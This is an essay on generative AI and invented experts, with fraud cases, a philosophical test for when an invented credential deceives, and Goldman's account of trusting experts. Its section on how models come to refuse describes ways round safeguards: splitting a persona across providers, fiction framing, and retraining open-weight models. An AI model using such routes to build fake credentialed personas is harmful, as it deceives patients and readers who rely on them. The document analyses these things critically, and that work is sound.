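# Whether generative AI should help create invented experts and fabricated credentials

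## What an invented expert is and what AI tools add

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, sound or video from a written request. A user can request an invented cardiologist, with a biography that includes a medical school and twenty years of practice, a portrait in a white coat, and four or five quotable remarks about blood pressure. Producing all of this takes a minute or two. A novelist may want it for a character, and a web designer may want it to fill a template until a clinic's real photographs arrive. A person selling supplements may want the same material to persuade pensioners, who would then be taking advice about their hearts from a doctor who does not exist.

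The biography reads the same in each case, but the audience believes different things about it, and the model usually has only the request to judge by. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, make the same distinction in medicine. They do not object to an AI-made patient in a training simulation, but they are concerned when somebody presents an AI-made story of a treatment as a real patient's experience. Some clinicians want artificial doctors on screen, and the pilot study *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education* treats them as a way to explain care to more people.

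An *invented expert* is a made-up person whom someone gives qualifications or standing and presents to an audience as real. A *fabricated credential* is a false claim to a degree, a licence, a post or a professional record, and the person making the claim may be real or invented. A cardiologist in a novel is *disclosed fiction* rather than an invented expert, because readers know she does not exist. Disclosed fiction is invented material whose intended audience knows, or can plainly see, that it is made up.

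### Impersonation, exaggeration and accident

The most familiar kind of fake doctor is probably an impersonation, which uses a real person's name, face or voice without consent. David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool, learned from a colleague in August 2025 that he was on TikTok. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, traced the clips to genuine conference footage of him that had been altered to show him talking about the menopause and recommending a probiotic (*Revealed*, 2025). Taylor-Robinson could object that he had never said any of it, and his university could report the videos on his behalf. An invented cardiologist has no real counterpart who could object. Baydili and colleagues also distinguish impersonators, who take over a clinician's existing authority, from the makers of fictitious clinicians, who have to build that authority from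 nothing.

Real people also exaggerate their credentials. Scott Thompson ran Yahoo for a few months in 2012 and left after an investor pointed out that his official biography listed a computer science degree he did not have. The degree was fabricated, but Thompson was a real person whom a board could question. Linus Pauling, by contrast, had won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and for peace before he began telling the public, in 1970, that large doses of vitamin C would ward off colds. Anyone who checked his credentials would have found them genuine, but they were in another subject.

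Chatbots can also invent experts without being asked to, because they sometimes hallucinate names, quotations or references that correspond to nothing. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer ran a summer supplement full of imaginary books and untraceable experts. Marco Buscaglia, the freelance writer responsible for much of it, said in IBJ's *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up* (2025) that he had used chatbots and failed to check the results. According to PEN America's *AI generated fake book reflects danger to journalism*, one of the experts was presented as a Cornell food anthropologist but does not appear in Cornell's staff directory. The supplement misled readers as much as a deliberate fraud would have, but a rule against fulfilling requests for fake experts would not have prevented this if nobody asked for one.

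It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether an expert was invented by accident or on purpose. In June 2026 Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, listed five nonexistent EFF staff members whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months. His post, which is tagged *hallucinations* on Techdirt, leaves open whether the site was hallucinating people or fabricating them. Pen names can also make it hard to tell whether an expert is invented. Indicator's *A real doctor used a pseudonym to post viral health AI slop* found a real physician behind the "Dr. Kim Bado" of a popular Facebook page.

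### Two cases from 2020

Invented experts existed before chatbots, and two cases from the summer of 2020 show roughly how much work creating them used to take.

Articles began to appear under the name Oliver Taylor in late December 2019. Online profiles described him as a student at the University of Birmingham who liked coffee and politics and came from a traditional Jewish home. His name was on half a dozen editorials and blog posts, including some in the Jerusalem Post and the Times of Israel. An article under his name in The Algemeiner, an American Jewish newspaper, called the London academic Mazen Masri and his wife, the Palestinian rights campaigner Ryvka Barnard, terrorist sympathisers, which they deny. War on Want, the charity where Barnard worked, dates the article to 7 April 2020. Masri looked up the author's photograph and thought something about the face was off. Reuters' *Deepfake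 used to attack activist couple shows new disinformation frontier* (2020) reported that the university had no record of Taylor. Six experts thought the portrait had the marks of a synthetic image, and one pointed to a distorted background and glitches around the collar.

Little else supported Taylor's identity. He had a Gmail address, a British phone number that played an automated error message, and an account on the question-and-answer site Quora that was active for two days. This was enough because he pitched by email, asked for no money, and dealt with editors who did not press him on who he was. After Reuters started asking questions, The Algemeiner and the Times of Israel deleted his work. Taylor emailed both to protest, so someone was still operating the persona, though Reuters could not establish who.

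His claim to authority was modest, a university place and a few bylines, but the network around "Raphael Badani" claimed stronger credentials. The Daily Beast's *Right wing media outlets duped by a Middle East propaganda campaign*, published about a week before the Reuters report, identified at least 19 personas who had placed more than 90 opinion pieces in 46 publications in a year. The pieces praised the United Arab Emirates and urged a harder line on Qatar, Turkey and Iran. Badani was a Newsmax columnist and "geopolitical risk consultant" whose LinkedIn page listed degrees from George Washington and Georgetown. Another persona, Cindy Xi, claimed a doctorate from the National University of Singapore, which could find no matching record.

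Badani's face belonged to Barry Dadon, a businessman in San Diego. The operators took one picture from Dadon's blog and another from his wife's Facebook page. A case can therefore combine invention with impersonation, as this one did by attaching a stolen face to a made-up name and career. The operators mirrored and cropped their stolen photographs so that a reverse image search would miss the originals. They seem to have used AI-generated faces for a handful of other personas, but these had visible flaws. Joseph Labba, for example, had an oddly smooth left ear and three teeth where there should have been four.

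Both investigations found signs of AI only in the portraits. Language models in 2019 could not reliably sustain an argument for the length of a newspaper column, so people had to write the ninety-odd articles, the covering emails and the life stories, and keep the details consistent. They did not always succeed, and one persona, Amani Shahan, was a man in some author notes and a woman in others. Shahan also claimed a job ghostwriting for The Daily Beast. The operators built two websites, The Arab Eye and Persia Now, to give the personas a publication record.

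### Which parts a tool can now supply

An invented expert has perhaps eight parts. Current AI tools can make nearly all of them, but several are of little use until someone accepts, hosts or publishes them.

| Part | What can make it | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A chatbot | Nothing |
| Face | An image generator | A profile or page to appear on |
| Voice | A speech generator, often paired with a video avatar | A channel or a phone line |
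| Biography | A chatbot | A profile, or an editor who prints it |
| Credential | A chatbot for the claim, an image generator for a certificate | An entry in the issuing body's own records |
| Published work | A chatbot | A newspaper, bookshop or platform that carries it |
| Institution | A chatbot, for the text and code of a website | A domain, a host, an address that survives a check |
| Replies to questions | A chatbot, or a voice model for calls | An inbox or number, and someone to connect it |

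Even an invented expert's name, the easiest part to make up, now tends to come from an AI tool. *This is Medical Advice*, a self-published 2026 investigation by the blogger codysumter, examines a YouTube channel fronted by an invented cardiac surgeon called Claire Whitmore. Codysumter asked ChatGPT a hundred times for a convincing woman doctor's name for such a channel. It suggested "Claire Whitmore" 7% of the time and "Laura Bennett" 41%, and a search of social media turned up fake doctors under every common suggestion. Reusing common AI suggestions can therefore make fake experts easier to find. The name Claire Whitmore also helped the channel by accident, because a real doctor with a similar name works at a well-known medical school and some viewers took the search result as proof that Whitmore was real.

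AI-generated faces have improved since Joseph Labba's, with its flawed teeth, and they now move and talk. Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) points out that anybody can make realistic video of people who do not exist. Indicator's *AI generated doctors are dispensing dubious health advice* describes "Dr. Valentine", an avatar in surgical scrubs whose clip about soaking one's feet in hydrogen peroxide drew over 275,000 likes. Some videos still have flaws, such as the robotic accent and smeared name badge that codysumter noticed on Claire Whitmore. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners took a cloned voice for the real speaker about 80% of the time and recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. The second figure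 is the relevant one here, since an invented cardiologist has no real voice to compare hers with. However, the experiment used clones of actual people's voices, so the figure may not carry over exactly to voices made from scratch.

AI tools save the most work in the writing. Baydili and colleagues describe a study by Menz and colleagues, who used a public language model to produce 102 disinformation articles about vaccines and e-cigarettes in 65 minutes, and other tools to make 20 realistic images in under two minutes. That is more articles than the Badani network placed in a year. The comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because the articles were about 170 words each, closer to a short blog post than a column, and nobody had to persuade an editor to run them. Placing the work was a large part of what the Badani operators did. A model can write a good pitch, but an editor still has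 to accept the piece, usually without knowing that the expert is invented. Online shops and video platforms have fewer requirements. On Amazon, codysumter found books by various Claire Whitmores on subjects from dementia to home-made dog food.

There are limits to how well AI tools can fake credentials and institutions. A chatbot can write that Dr Whitmore trained at a famous hospital, and an image generator can draw her diploma, but neither can put her on a medical register or into a university's database. An email to the university exposed Cindy Xi in 2020, and it would still expose her today. Websites leave records as well. The Daily Beast linked The Arab Eye to Persia Now because the two shared a Google Analytics account, an internet address and a set of encryption certificates, and better prose would not have hidden any of these. AI agents, models that can operate a web browser, can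 fill in the registration forms, but a company still has to accept the registration and will usually keep a record of it.

Journalists used to be able to detect an invented expert by following up. Oliver Taylor's phone did not work, and a persona with no knowledge behind it could not say much in reply. A chatbot can answer on any subject in seconds, as British reporters who put out requests for comment have found. Waugh (2025), in *Virtual reality*, describes a "science educator" who offered views on avocados, employee benefits and music streaming. She stopped replying when Press Gazette, the journalism trade title Waugh was writing for, asked for a photograph with her hand in front of her face. Image generators handled that pose badly at the time, so the test was only useful for a short period. The practice has continued, and Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes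 and others is AI-generated*, reports that an art therapist quoted by Vice and Forbes was also AI-generated.

### How a model comes to refuse

The companies that run these models do turn some requests away, and the refusal can arise in more than one place.

Much of it comes from training. A language model is first trained to continue text, and at that stage it will continue a fake surgeon's CV as readily as any other document. Developers then train it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, which come from people or from other models applying written rules. Each round makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely, so if raters rate a polite refusal above a forged medical licence, the model comes to refuse politely. The result is a tendency rather than a list of banned requests, so a reworded request may get a different answer, and the model sometimes refuses a legitimate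 one (a *false refusal*).

Many services add filters that are separate from the model. A filter is usually a smaller model, called a classifier, that scores the request, the answer or both, and blocks anything above a threshold. An image service may check the wording of a request before generating the picture, then check the picture itself. The user may see much the same message whether the refusal came from the model or a filter, which makes refusals hard to study from outside.

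The provider can also review an account's history and close the account. One biography of a cardiologist is unremarkable, but forty in an afternoon, each linking to the same supplement shop, would interest an investigator. However, the provider would see this pattern only after the biographies had been written.

These safeguards work less well when different companies' tools make different parts of the expert. Somebody can get the name and script from one company, the face from another and the voice from a third, so that no company handles the whole invented doctor. Each request then looks harmless, or at least ambiguous. For example, codysumter told ChatGPT that the persona was AI-generated but not whether viewers would learn this, and ChatGPT suggested names. People can also avoid the companies by downloading an open-weight model, one whose files the developer has published, and running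 it on their own machines. The developer then can't close their accounts or enforce a filter, and a user with some skill can remove the one remaining safeguard, the model's training, by training it further.

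## Where fiction ends and deception begins

Training, filters and account reviews can only work if someone has decided which invented doctors are objectionable. The wording of a biography is not enough to decide this. Philosophers reached a similar conclusion about fiction in general half a century ago, and their reasons suggest what to consider instead.

### Fiction, lying and deception

In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, Searle (1975) compared a New York Times report about property taxes with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which a young officer potters about a Dublin garden in 1916. Both writers use words in their ordinary senses, but the reporter is making assertions. Asserting something commits her to its truth, to having evidence or reasons for it, and to believing it. She would be mistaken or lying if the officials in her report did not exist, whereas Murdoch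 made no mistake in describing an officer who never existed.

Searle argues that Murdoch only pretends to make assertions. She does so without intending to deceive, like a man playing Nixon in a game of charades rather than one posing as Nixon to get past the Secret Service. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Conan Doyle pretends to be "John Watson, M.D.", an army doctor recounting what he saw. A supplement seller who writes as an invented cardiologist produces much the same kind of sentence. In Searle's view, Conan Doyle is not lying because writers and readers share conventions that suspend the usual commitments of assertion. These conventions are not part of what the words mean, so no feature of the text can prove that it is fiction. Searle concludes that whether a text is fiction depends on the author's intentions.

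The conventions of fiction rarely free a writer from every commitment to the truth. Searle points out that Conan Doyle would have made a mistake if he had sent Holmes and Watson from Baker Street to Paddington Station by a geographically impossible route, even though inventing Watson was not a mistake.

Kendall Walton's theory depends less on an author's intentions, which other people cannot see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) compares it with several rivals. Walton starts from children's games in which tree stumps count as bears. The stumps are props, and a text is fiction if its function is to be a prop for make-believe. That function depends partly on what the author intended and partly on how people can appropriately use the work. Critics object that this definition counts too many works as fiction. Walton accepts that it might include a vividly written history,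 since the history prompts readers to imagine events that they also believe happened. This makes the theory hard to apply to invented experts, because a good testimonial gets customers both to picture the cardiologist in her clinic and to believe she exists.

Greg Currie's theory works better. Currie thinks that an author of fiction intends readers to make believe the content, and to do so because they recognise that intention. A supplement seller cannot want customers to recognise such an intention, because the sale depends on their not recognising it.

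Philosophers still disagree about how to classify some inventions. In 1980 the Washington Post published "Jimmy's World", Janet Cooke's article about a child heroin addict who turned out not to exist, and Cooke later returned the Pulitzer Prize it had won. Harry Deutsch, who defines fiction as making up stories, calls the article fiction masquerading as fact. Theories like Currie's can count it as non-fiction, because Cooke asserted it and wanted readers to take it as true. Under either classification, the article presented an invented child to the Post's readers as real, so a test for invented experts can leave the classification open.

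In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that you believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. Novelists normally don't intend readers to believe their stories. However, Mahon also describes a "fiction lie", in which a novelist hopes that readers will take the novel for a true story in disguise, so something called a story can still be a lie.

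Deception is narrower than lying in that, on the traditional definition, it succeeds only when someone ends up with a false belief, whereas a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. It is broader in that it does not require a statement. Mahon gives the example of wearing a police uniform when one is not a police officer, and a generated portrait in a white coat could deceive in the same way, even without a biography. True statements can also deceive, as when an academic with a doctorate books a restaurant table as "Dr", hoping that the staff will take him for a physician. People can also deceive someone they are not addressing, such as an eavesdropper.

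### A test based on the audience

These accounts suggest that using an invented expert or a fabricated credential is deceptive when the people who receive the claim don't know it is invented and rely on the credential, for example by buying, publishing or swallowing something because a cardiologist recommended it. If they know it is invented, it is disclosed fiction, however realistic the writing.

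The first question comes from the definition of lying, widened to cover people the author never addressed. The second is close to Currie's condition that readers recognise what the author is doing. The third comes from none of the definitions, and is included because falsely believing that a cardiologist exists does little harm until somebody defers to her.

Suppose that a chatbot has written this biography:

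> Dr Odile Farncombe is a consultant cardiologist with twenty-two years' experience of treating high blood pressure. She trained in Edinburgh, lectures widely on diet and the heart, and recommends a daily beetroot supplement to her own patients.

Here are six things that somebody could do with it, without changing a word.

| Use | Who receives it | Do they know she is invented? | Do they rely on her credential? | Verdict |
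|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novel | Readers | Yes | No | Disclosed fiction |
| A satirical column about health fads | Readers | Yes, if they get the joke | Only if they miss it | Disclosed fiction, with some risk |
| A training exercise for nurses | Nurses, after a briefing | Yes | Only inside the exercise | Disclosed fiction |
| Placeholder text on a draft website | The designer and the client | Yes | No | Disclosed fiction until launch |
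| A live product page | Customers | No | Yes | Deception |
| A comment sent to a journalist | The journalist, then readers | No | Yes | Deception |

The nurses act on Dr Farncombe's advice only on a pretend ward, but they will use some of what they learn about medicine on a real one. Searle's point about Paddington Station applies here, because the instructor is pretending that Dr Farncombe exists but is still making real claims about blood pressure. If the exercise taught nurses that beetroot can replace a patient's tablets, it could do a lot of harm even though nobody believed the doctor was real.

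The placeholder can become deceptive without anyone editing it. If the client launches the site and forgets about the page, customers will read it, and they have no reason to doubt that Dr Farncombe is real. Perhaps nobody meant to deceive them. Many philosophers think deception must be intentional and would say the page merely misleads, but that doesn't leave the customers any better off.

The seller might add a line to the product page's footer saying that some profiles are illustrative. This would change the verdict only if customers read the line and understood that it referred to Dr Farncombe, because the second question is about what they know. The verdict would also stay the same if the supplement turned out to work, because customers would still have bought it on the word of a cardiologist who does not exist.

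The journalist who receives the comment may check the register, find no Dr Farncombe and delete the email, so that neither the journalist nor any reader relies on it. It would be odd to excuse the sender for that reason, because a failed lie is still a lie. The third question should therefore cover reliance the sender is trying to bring about as well as reliance that happens.

### Pen names and academic hoaxes

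A pen name hides who wrote something, but it often claims no qualification. Many early readers of George Eliot thought the author was a man, and some guessed a clergyman, but Marian Evans, who wrote under that name, had not claimed a divinity degree for them to rely on.

J. K. Rowling's detective novels are a less clear case. The first appeared in 2013 under the name Robert Galbraith, with an author's note describing years in the plain-clothes branch of the Royal Military Police and then a job in civilian security. The note disclosed that the name was a pseudonym, but not that the career was made up. Readers might have trusted the details of police work a little more because of the note, but not much else depended on those details. In a home security manual, the same note would have been a fabricated credential that people could act on.

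A group of mostly French mathematicians began publishing under the name Nicolas Bourbaki in the 1930s. They said he came from an imaginary country, Poldevia, and later gave him a post at the University of Nancago, a name that blends Nancy and Chicago. Some people believed he was real, at least for a while. When the American mathematician Ralph Boas wrote in an encyclopaedia yearbook that Bourbaki was a group, the group sent an indignant letter in Bourbaki's name and spread a rumour that Boas did not exist.

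So part of Bourbaki's audience did not know, and the group enjoyed keeping it that way. Their defense rests on the third question. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, and attributing it to Nancago makes it no stronger. Many readers must have trusted the later volumes because of the name instead of checking everything, but by then the group had earned its reputation with its own mathematics.

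The physicist Alan Sokal used a similar argument to defend his 1996 hoax. The cultural studies journal Social Text had published his essay claiming, among much deliberate nonsense, that quantum gravity had progressive political implications. In a second article, *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, Sokal insisted that every work he had cited was real and every quotation accurate. He really was a professor of physics at New York University. He had faked only his belief in the argument, and he thought that editors should judge ideas without regard to their source.

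Under the audience test, Sokal's hoax contains no invented expert, although the editors did rely on a credential. A letter in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), a collection of responses to the affair, quotes their explanation that they had taken the essay for an "earnest attempt by a professional scientist". According to New World Encyclopedia's *Sokal affair*, they had asked him to cut most of the footnotes and much of the philosophy, and when he would not cooperate, they published the essay because of his credentials. Sokal did hold those credentials, but he was not sincere in what he wrote. If he only wanted the editors to think that *he* believed the essay, he may not strictly have lied, but on Mahon's account he would still have been trying to deceive them.

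The literary theorist Stanley Fish thought this deception undermined the whole experiment. He argued in the New York Times that scholars have to trust their colleagues' reports because they cannot rediscover every fact for themselves. The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel replied in Lingua Franca that this is true of experiments, since a referee cannot watch them and has to trust the researchers' account of what they did and found. Sokal's essay reported no experiments, and anyone who understood the physics could see what was wrong with it by reading it.

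Their answer seems right about Sokal, who conceded in any case that deception undercuts the trust professional communities depend on. It counts heavily against a later hoax modeled on his. Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian (a different Boghossian) sent 20 hoax papers to journals under pseudonyms. By their own count, reported in Times Higher Education, journals had accepted seven and put four online by the time the hoax became public.

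The best-known paper was credited to "Helen Wilson", who supposedly had a doctorate in feminist studies and was lead researcher at the Portland Ungendering Research Initiative. Simple Justice's *Publius the Mutt* (2018) reported that the initiative's website went up four days after the paper was submitted. Neither Wilson nor the initiative existed, as The Stranger later noted. The paper described how dog owners in Portland parks had behaved when their animals mounted one another. Boghossian and Nagel thought a referee must take such reports of observations on trust, and here the person vouching for them was invented too. The hoaxers wanted to expose weak journals and eventually admitted the hoax. Both facts bear on whether the deception was justified, but it was still a deception, because the editors did not know about the hoax and relied on Wilson when they accepted the paper.

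### Doctors on screen and professors as traps

Some artificial experts do better than Helen Wilson. *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education* describes a Mayo Clinic pilot in which 30 surgical patients saw an animated replica of a surgeon who had treated them. Researchers told all the patients that it was an AI replica, and every patient rated it trustworthy. The researchers trained it on photographs of the surgeon and a 15-second voice recording. It answered questions about topics such as pain and surgical drains by playing recorded replies that the surgical team controlled.

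These patients were relying on a medical credential, perhaps more than any supplement customer does, but the credential was real and the surgeon's team stood behind the advice. About 23% had difficulty distinguishing the avatar from a real person, which matters less because the surgeon exists. The researchers conclude that openness about the technology increased trust, but the study cannot show this because it had no comparison group of patients who weren't told. They also suggest that knowing the surgeon played a large part.

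An invented avatar would need a fuller disclosure than "AI-generated video". If a clinic showed Dr Farncombe on a screen with only that notice, patients would know that the picture was artificial but could reasonably conclude that a cardiologist of that name had written the script and agreed to the use of her likeness. The notice would have to state that Dr Farncombe does not exist, and preferably who checked the advice.

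Researchers also invent experts to deceive machines. In *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (Baxi, 2025), one model interviews another about a familiar idea such as natural selection. The interviewer asks for the central idea, then an example, then a checkable detail. In the fourth turn it introduces an invented authority, such as "Professor Eleanor Vance of the Zurich Institute for Theoretical Biology", or a made-up technical term. The fifth turn tests whether a model that has accepted the fiction will embellish it. Baxi had a model generate the fabrications, then checked by hand, partly through Google Scholar, that they did not exist.

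It is doubtful whether anyone can lie to a language model. The traditional definition of lying requires the speaker to believe the addressee is a person, and Mahon lists robots among the things one cannot lie to. Deception is defined more loosely, to cover anything that can have beliefs, but people disagree about whether language models can. The audience test is easier to apply, because no human being takes a pill or cites a theorem on Professor Vance's word. People who read the paper know that she is a trap, much as readers of *The Haunting of Hill House* know that its heroine, who has the same name, is fictional.

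The trap's value to the research is less clear. Baxi ran it on nine models and concluded that rejecting fabrications strongly predicts how reliable a model is in general. But the paper reports a negative correlation (−0.817), which on Baxi's own scales would mean that models that were more accurate about the trap scored worse overall. The invented professors may still be a good way to catch a credulous model, but that figure is weak evidence that they are.

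### When the label falls off

All of these verdicts depend on the fiction staying labelled as fiction. If Searle is right, the conventions that make a novel fiction lie outside the meaning of its sentences, in things like the cover, the shelf in the bookshop and the reader's habits. Someone who copies out a paragraph therefore doesn't copy what marks it as fiction.

Orson Welles's 1938 radio production of *The War of the Worlds* opened with an announcement that it was a play, then imitated a news broadcast in which reporters interviewed an invented Princeton astronomer, Professor Pierson. Listeners who tuned in late heard the astronomer but missed the announcement. Newspapers exaggerated the panic that followed, but some people were undoubtedly frightened by the Martian invasion, which the professor had helped make credible.

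A more recent hoax was labeled as fiction in the text itself, but its claims still spread without the label. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts and two preprints, which are research papers posted online before peer review. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show students how information gets from the web into a chatbot's answers.

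The researcher who made up a disease to test AI also invented an expert, because she thought the hoax needed one. In an interview with Feltman, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explained that universities rank highly as sources and that people trust a human researcher more than a company, so she created a university and a researcher. His name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "the Lying Loser". The paper's methods section included a statement that the entire paper, including its 50 patients, was made up. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and part of the funding was attributed to the Sideshow Bob Foundation.

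By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was explaining what caused it. The paper had been labelled as fiction, but the chatbots left out the label when they described the disease. Futurism reports that in March 2026 ChatGPT described the condition to the journal Nature as probably made up, then treated it as real a few days later.

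People also dropped the label. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, an article on a nursing website, reports that three researchers at an Indian medical institute cited the preprints as genuine in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal later retracted the paper, and AI Central credits the retraction to questions from Nature rather than to any check by the authors, reviewers or editors. A citation consists of a name, a title and a date, so researchers could cite Dr Izgubljenovic without including anything from his methods section. A viral thread about the hoax then took a figure out of context, claiming that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. The figure was OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions people ask ChatGPT each day.

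The audience test gives different results for bixonimania's different audiences. Anyone who read the preprints with ordinary care would have learned by the methods section at the latest that the disease was invented. Someone with sore eyes who asked a chatbot had no such chance and might well have relied on the answer. Osmanovic Thunström could foresee this second audience because the experiment was meant to test whether the disease would reach them. She also told Feltman that she had wanted something "credible enough for a human eye that wouldn't care to look deeply into it". The experiment did show something worth knowing, and she consulted doctors and patients beforehand to limit the damage. These are good reasons to think the deception was defensible, though they do not show that nobody was deceived.

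### What a creator owes to people who missed the label

An author cannot be held responsible for everything strangers do with a text. If somebody crops the word "satire" from a screenshot of Dr Farncombe and posts it as advice, most of the blame is theirs. In one of Mahon's examples, a man persuades a friend to read a misguided book about vampires in England. On some definitions, he has deceived the friend if he wrote the book himself in order to mislead, but not if somebody else wrote it. The person who cropped the screenshot is closer to the man who wrote the book, because they manufactured the evidence by removing part of it.

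The original author bears some responsibility when it is easy to foresee that the material will be copied without its fictional context and that the copy could hurt someone. A novelist who invents a cardiologist as a character has little responsibility of this kind. But someone who posts realistic medical claims on an open website under an invented professor's name should expect search engines and chatbots to extract them.

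Putting the label in the part that people will copy solves much of the problem. For an invented expert, that part is usually the name or the credential, because quotations nearly always keep those. A designer can judge the layout of a draft website just as well if the doctor on it is called "Dr Sample Name", and if the site launches with that name still in place, it will embarrass the client but not mislead customers. The bixonimania team did put a warning in the author's name, but in a language that most readers of English-language preprints do not speak.

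Creators also have some responsibility for what happens afterwards. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued that one can deceive by omission, by letting someone acquire or keep a false belief. Others count only actions as deception. Even so, a creator who learns that patients are taking a fictional doctor's advice, and could easily correct them, has a weak excuse for keeping quiet.

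Deleting the original may be the wrong correction. The preprint server has taken down both bixonimania papers, which stops new readers from finding them but also stops anyone following an old citation from reaching the page where the authors admitted they made it all up. Keeping the page online with a prominent notice would better serve people who follow those citations.

### Objections to the test

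The most practical objection is that the test judges how a biography is used, but a model usually has to respond before then, with only the request to go on. A fraudster can say that the request is for a novel. The test also does not settle how often such fictional framing changes a model's answer, or how a model should answer when it cannot see the audience. It does identify the missing information, which a closer reading of the biography would not do.

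Some readers of the satirical column will also miss the joke, just as some mathematicians believed Bourbaki was a real person. The test does not specify how many misled readers are too many, and it is hard to see how it could. Misleading one reader in fifty about a politician's hat does little harm, but misleading one heart patient in fifty would be alarming. The threshold has to depend on the stakes, which people will disagree about.

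A more principled objection is that the third question is too lenient. Someone who invents a doctorate to impress people at parties may want only a little admiration, and nobody may rely on the claim in any other way. This is still plainly a lie on the traditional definition, and many people think lying wrongs the listener whatever the listener goes on to do. They could drop the third question and condemn every invented credential that isn't disclosed as fiction. But they would then have to condemn Bourbaki's post at Nancago, at least as far as it fooled anyone, and most people find Bourbaki amusing. It seems better to keep the question when deciding which invented experts deserve attention, as long as nobody treats passing it as proof of honesty.

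The second question may also be lenient if people can be influenced by an expert they know is fictional. The philosopher Derek Matravers argues that reading a vivid narrative is the same experience whether we think it is fiction, think it is fact or have no idea, and he cites psychological studies of how people process text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other philosophers reject this reading of the studies. Stacie Friend, for example, argues that ordinary readers bring different expectations to fiction and non-fiction. If Matravers is even partly right, a viewer could know that Dr Farncombe is fictional and still become slightly more inclined to buy beetroot.

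## Why a claimed credential makes people believe

The harm an invented expert does depends largely on whether people rely on the credential, and in medicine they often have little choice. Someone with high blood pressure could read the trials of beetroot juice, but would first have to learn enough statistics and physiology to tell a good trial from a bad one, so asking a doctor is quicker and usually wiser.

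The patient then has to know who is a doctor, a problem at least as old as Plato. In the *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell someone who pretends to be a doctor from someone who is one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up the question for novices, people who have no opinions in a field or too little confidence in them to judge what its experts say. He thinks novices can have their own reasons for believing that an expert has good reasons for a conclusion, even if they don't share the expert's reasons. He therefore thinks the philosopher John Hardwig went too far in describing a layperson's trust in an expert as necessarily blind.

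### What a novice can go on

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help a novice choose between two rival experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He was thinking of cases like a trial in which two specialists disagree. The same list can help someone decide whether a person is an expert at all, but then it matters how easily each kind of evidence can be faked.

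Expert-sounding arguments are now very easy to fake. Most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning a novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can still notice how the experts argue, such as whether one answers every objection while the other runs out of replies. Goldman accepts this as a sign of expertise, though not a conclusive one. He is warier of quick, smooth delivery, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound fluent without knowing much. A chatbot can answer quickly and smoothly on almost any subject, so both signs are weaker evidence than they were when Goldman wrote in 2001.

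Agreement is nearly as cheap, and Goldman uses probability to show when it is worth anything. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts' endorsements of it. On hearing both, a novice should multiply the odds that H is true by

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

If the second expert would go along with the first whether or not H is true, the second fraction equals 1 and the second endorsement adds nothing. Suppose a claim about beetroot starts at even odds, and a real cardiologist is three times as likely to endorse it if it is true. One endorsement raises its probability to 75%, and five independent ones raise it to over 99%. If a supplement seller wrote all five, they are no evidence for the claim, because the seller would have written them whether or not it was true. A customer who thinks they came from five separate cardiologists will still become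 almost certain of it. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* calls this a "synthetic chorus", and notes that one person can now assemble the clone websites, testimonials and profiles within hours.

An invented expert also hides who stands to gain from the advice. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by non-profit bodies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Readers who know who paid can allow for this. Customers would likewise discount a supplement seller's own praise of beetroot. The seller's best reason to invent the cardiologist Dr Farncombe may be that she appears to have nothing to gain.

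Goldman describes a credential as a summary of what other experts think. When a medical school awards a degree, it vouches that the graduate has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. People rely on credentials partly to avoid looking things up, so they may not check whether a claimed degree is real, and a false claim can last until someone does.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Judging an expert's past answers seems to require expertise, which novices lack, but he points out that a statement only experts can assess now can become one that anyone can check later. Only someone with astronomical knowledge can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, people who know nothing about air conditioning can tell when theirs starts working again.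 An invented expert can provide made-up testimonials, but not a repair that the novice can check.

Track records also explain why credentials deserve any trust. People who have repeatedly been right train others and vouch for them, so a novice can reasonably expect the trainees to be good too. A credential lets its holder benefit from the track record of the people who vouched for them, and someone who fabricates a credential gets that benefit without the training.

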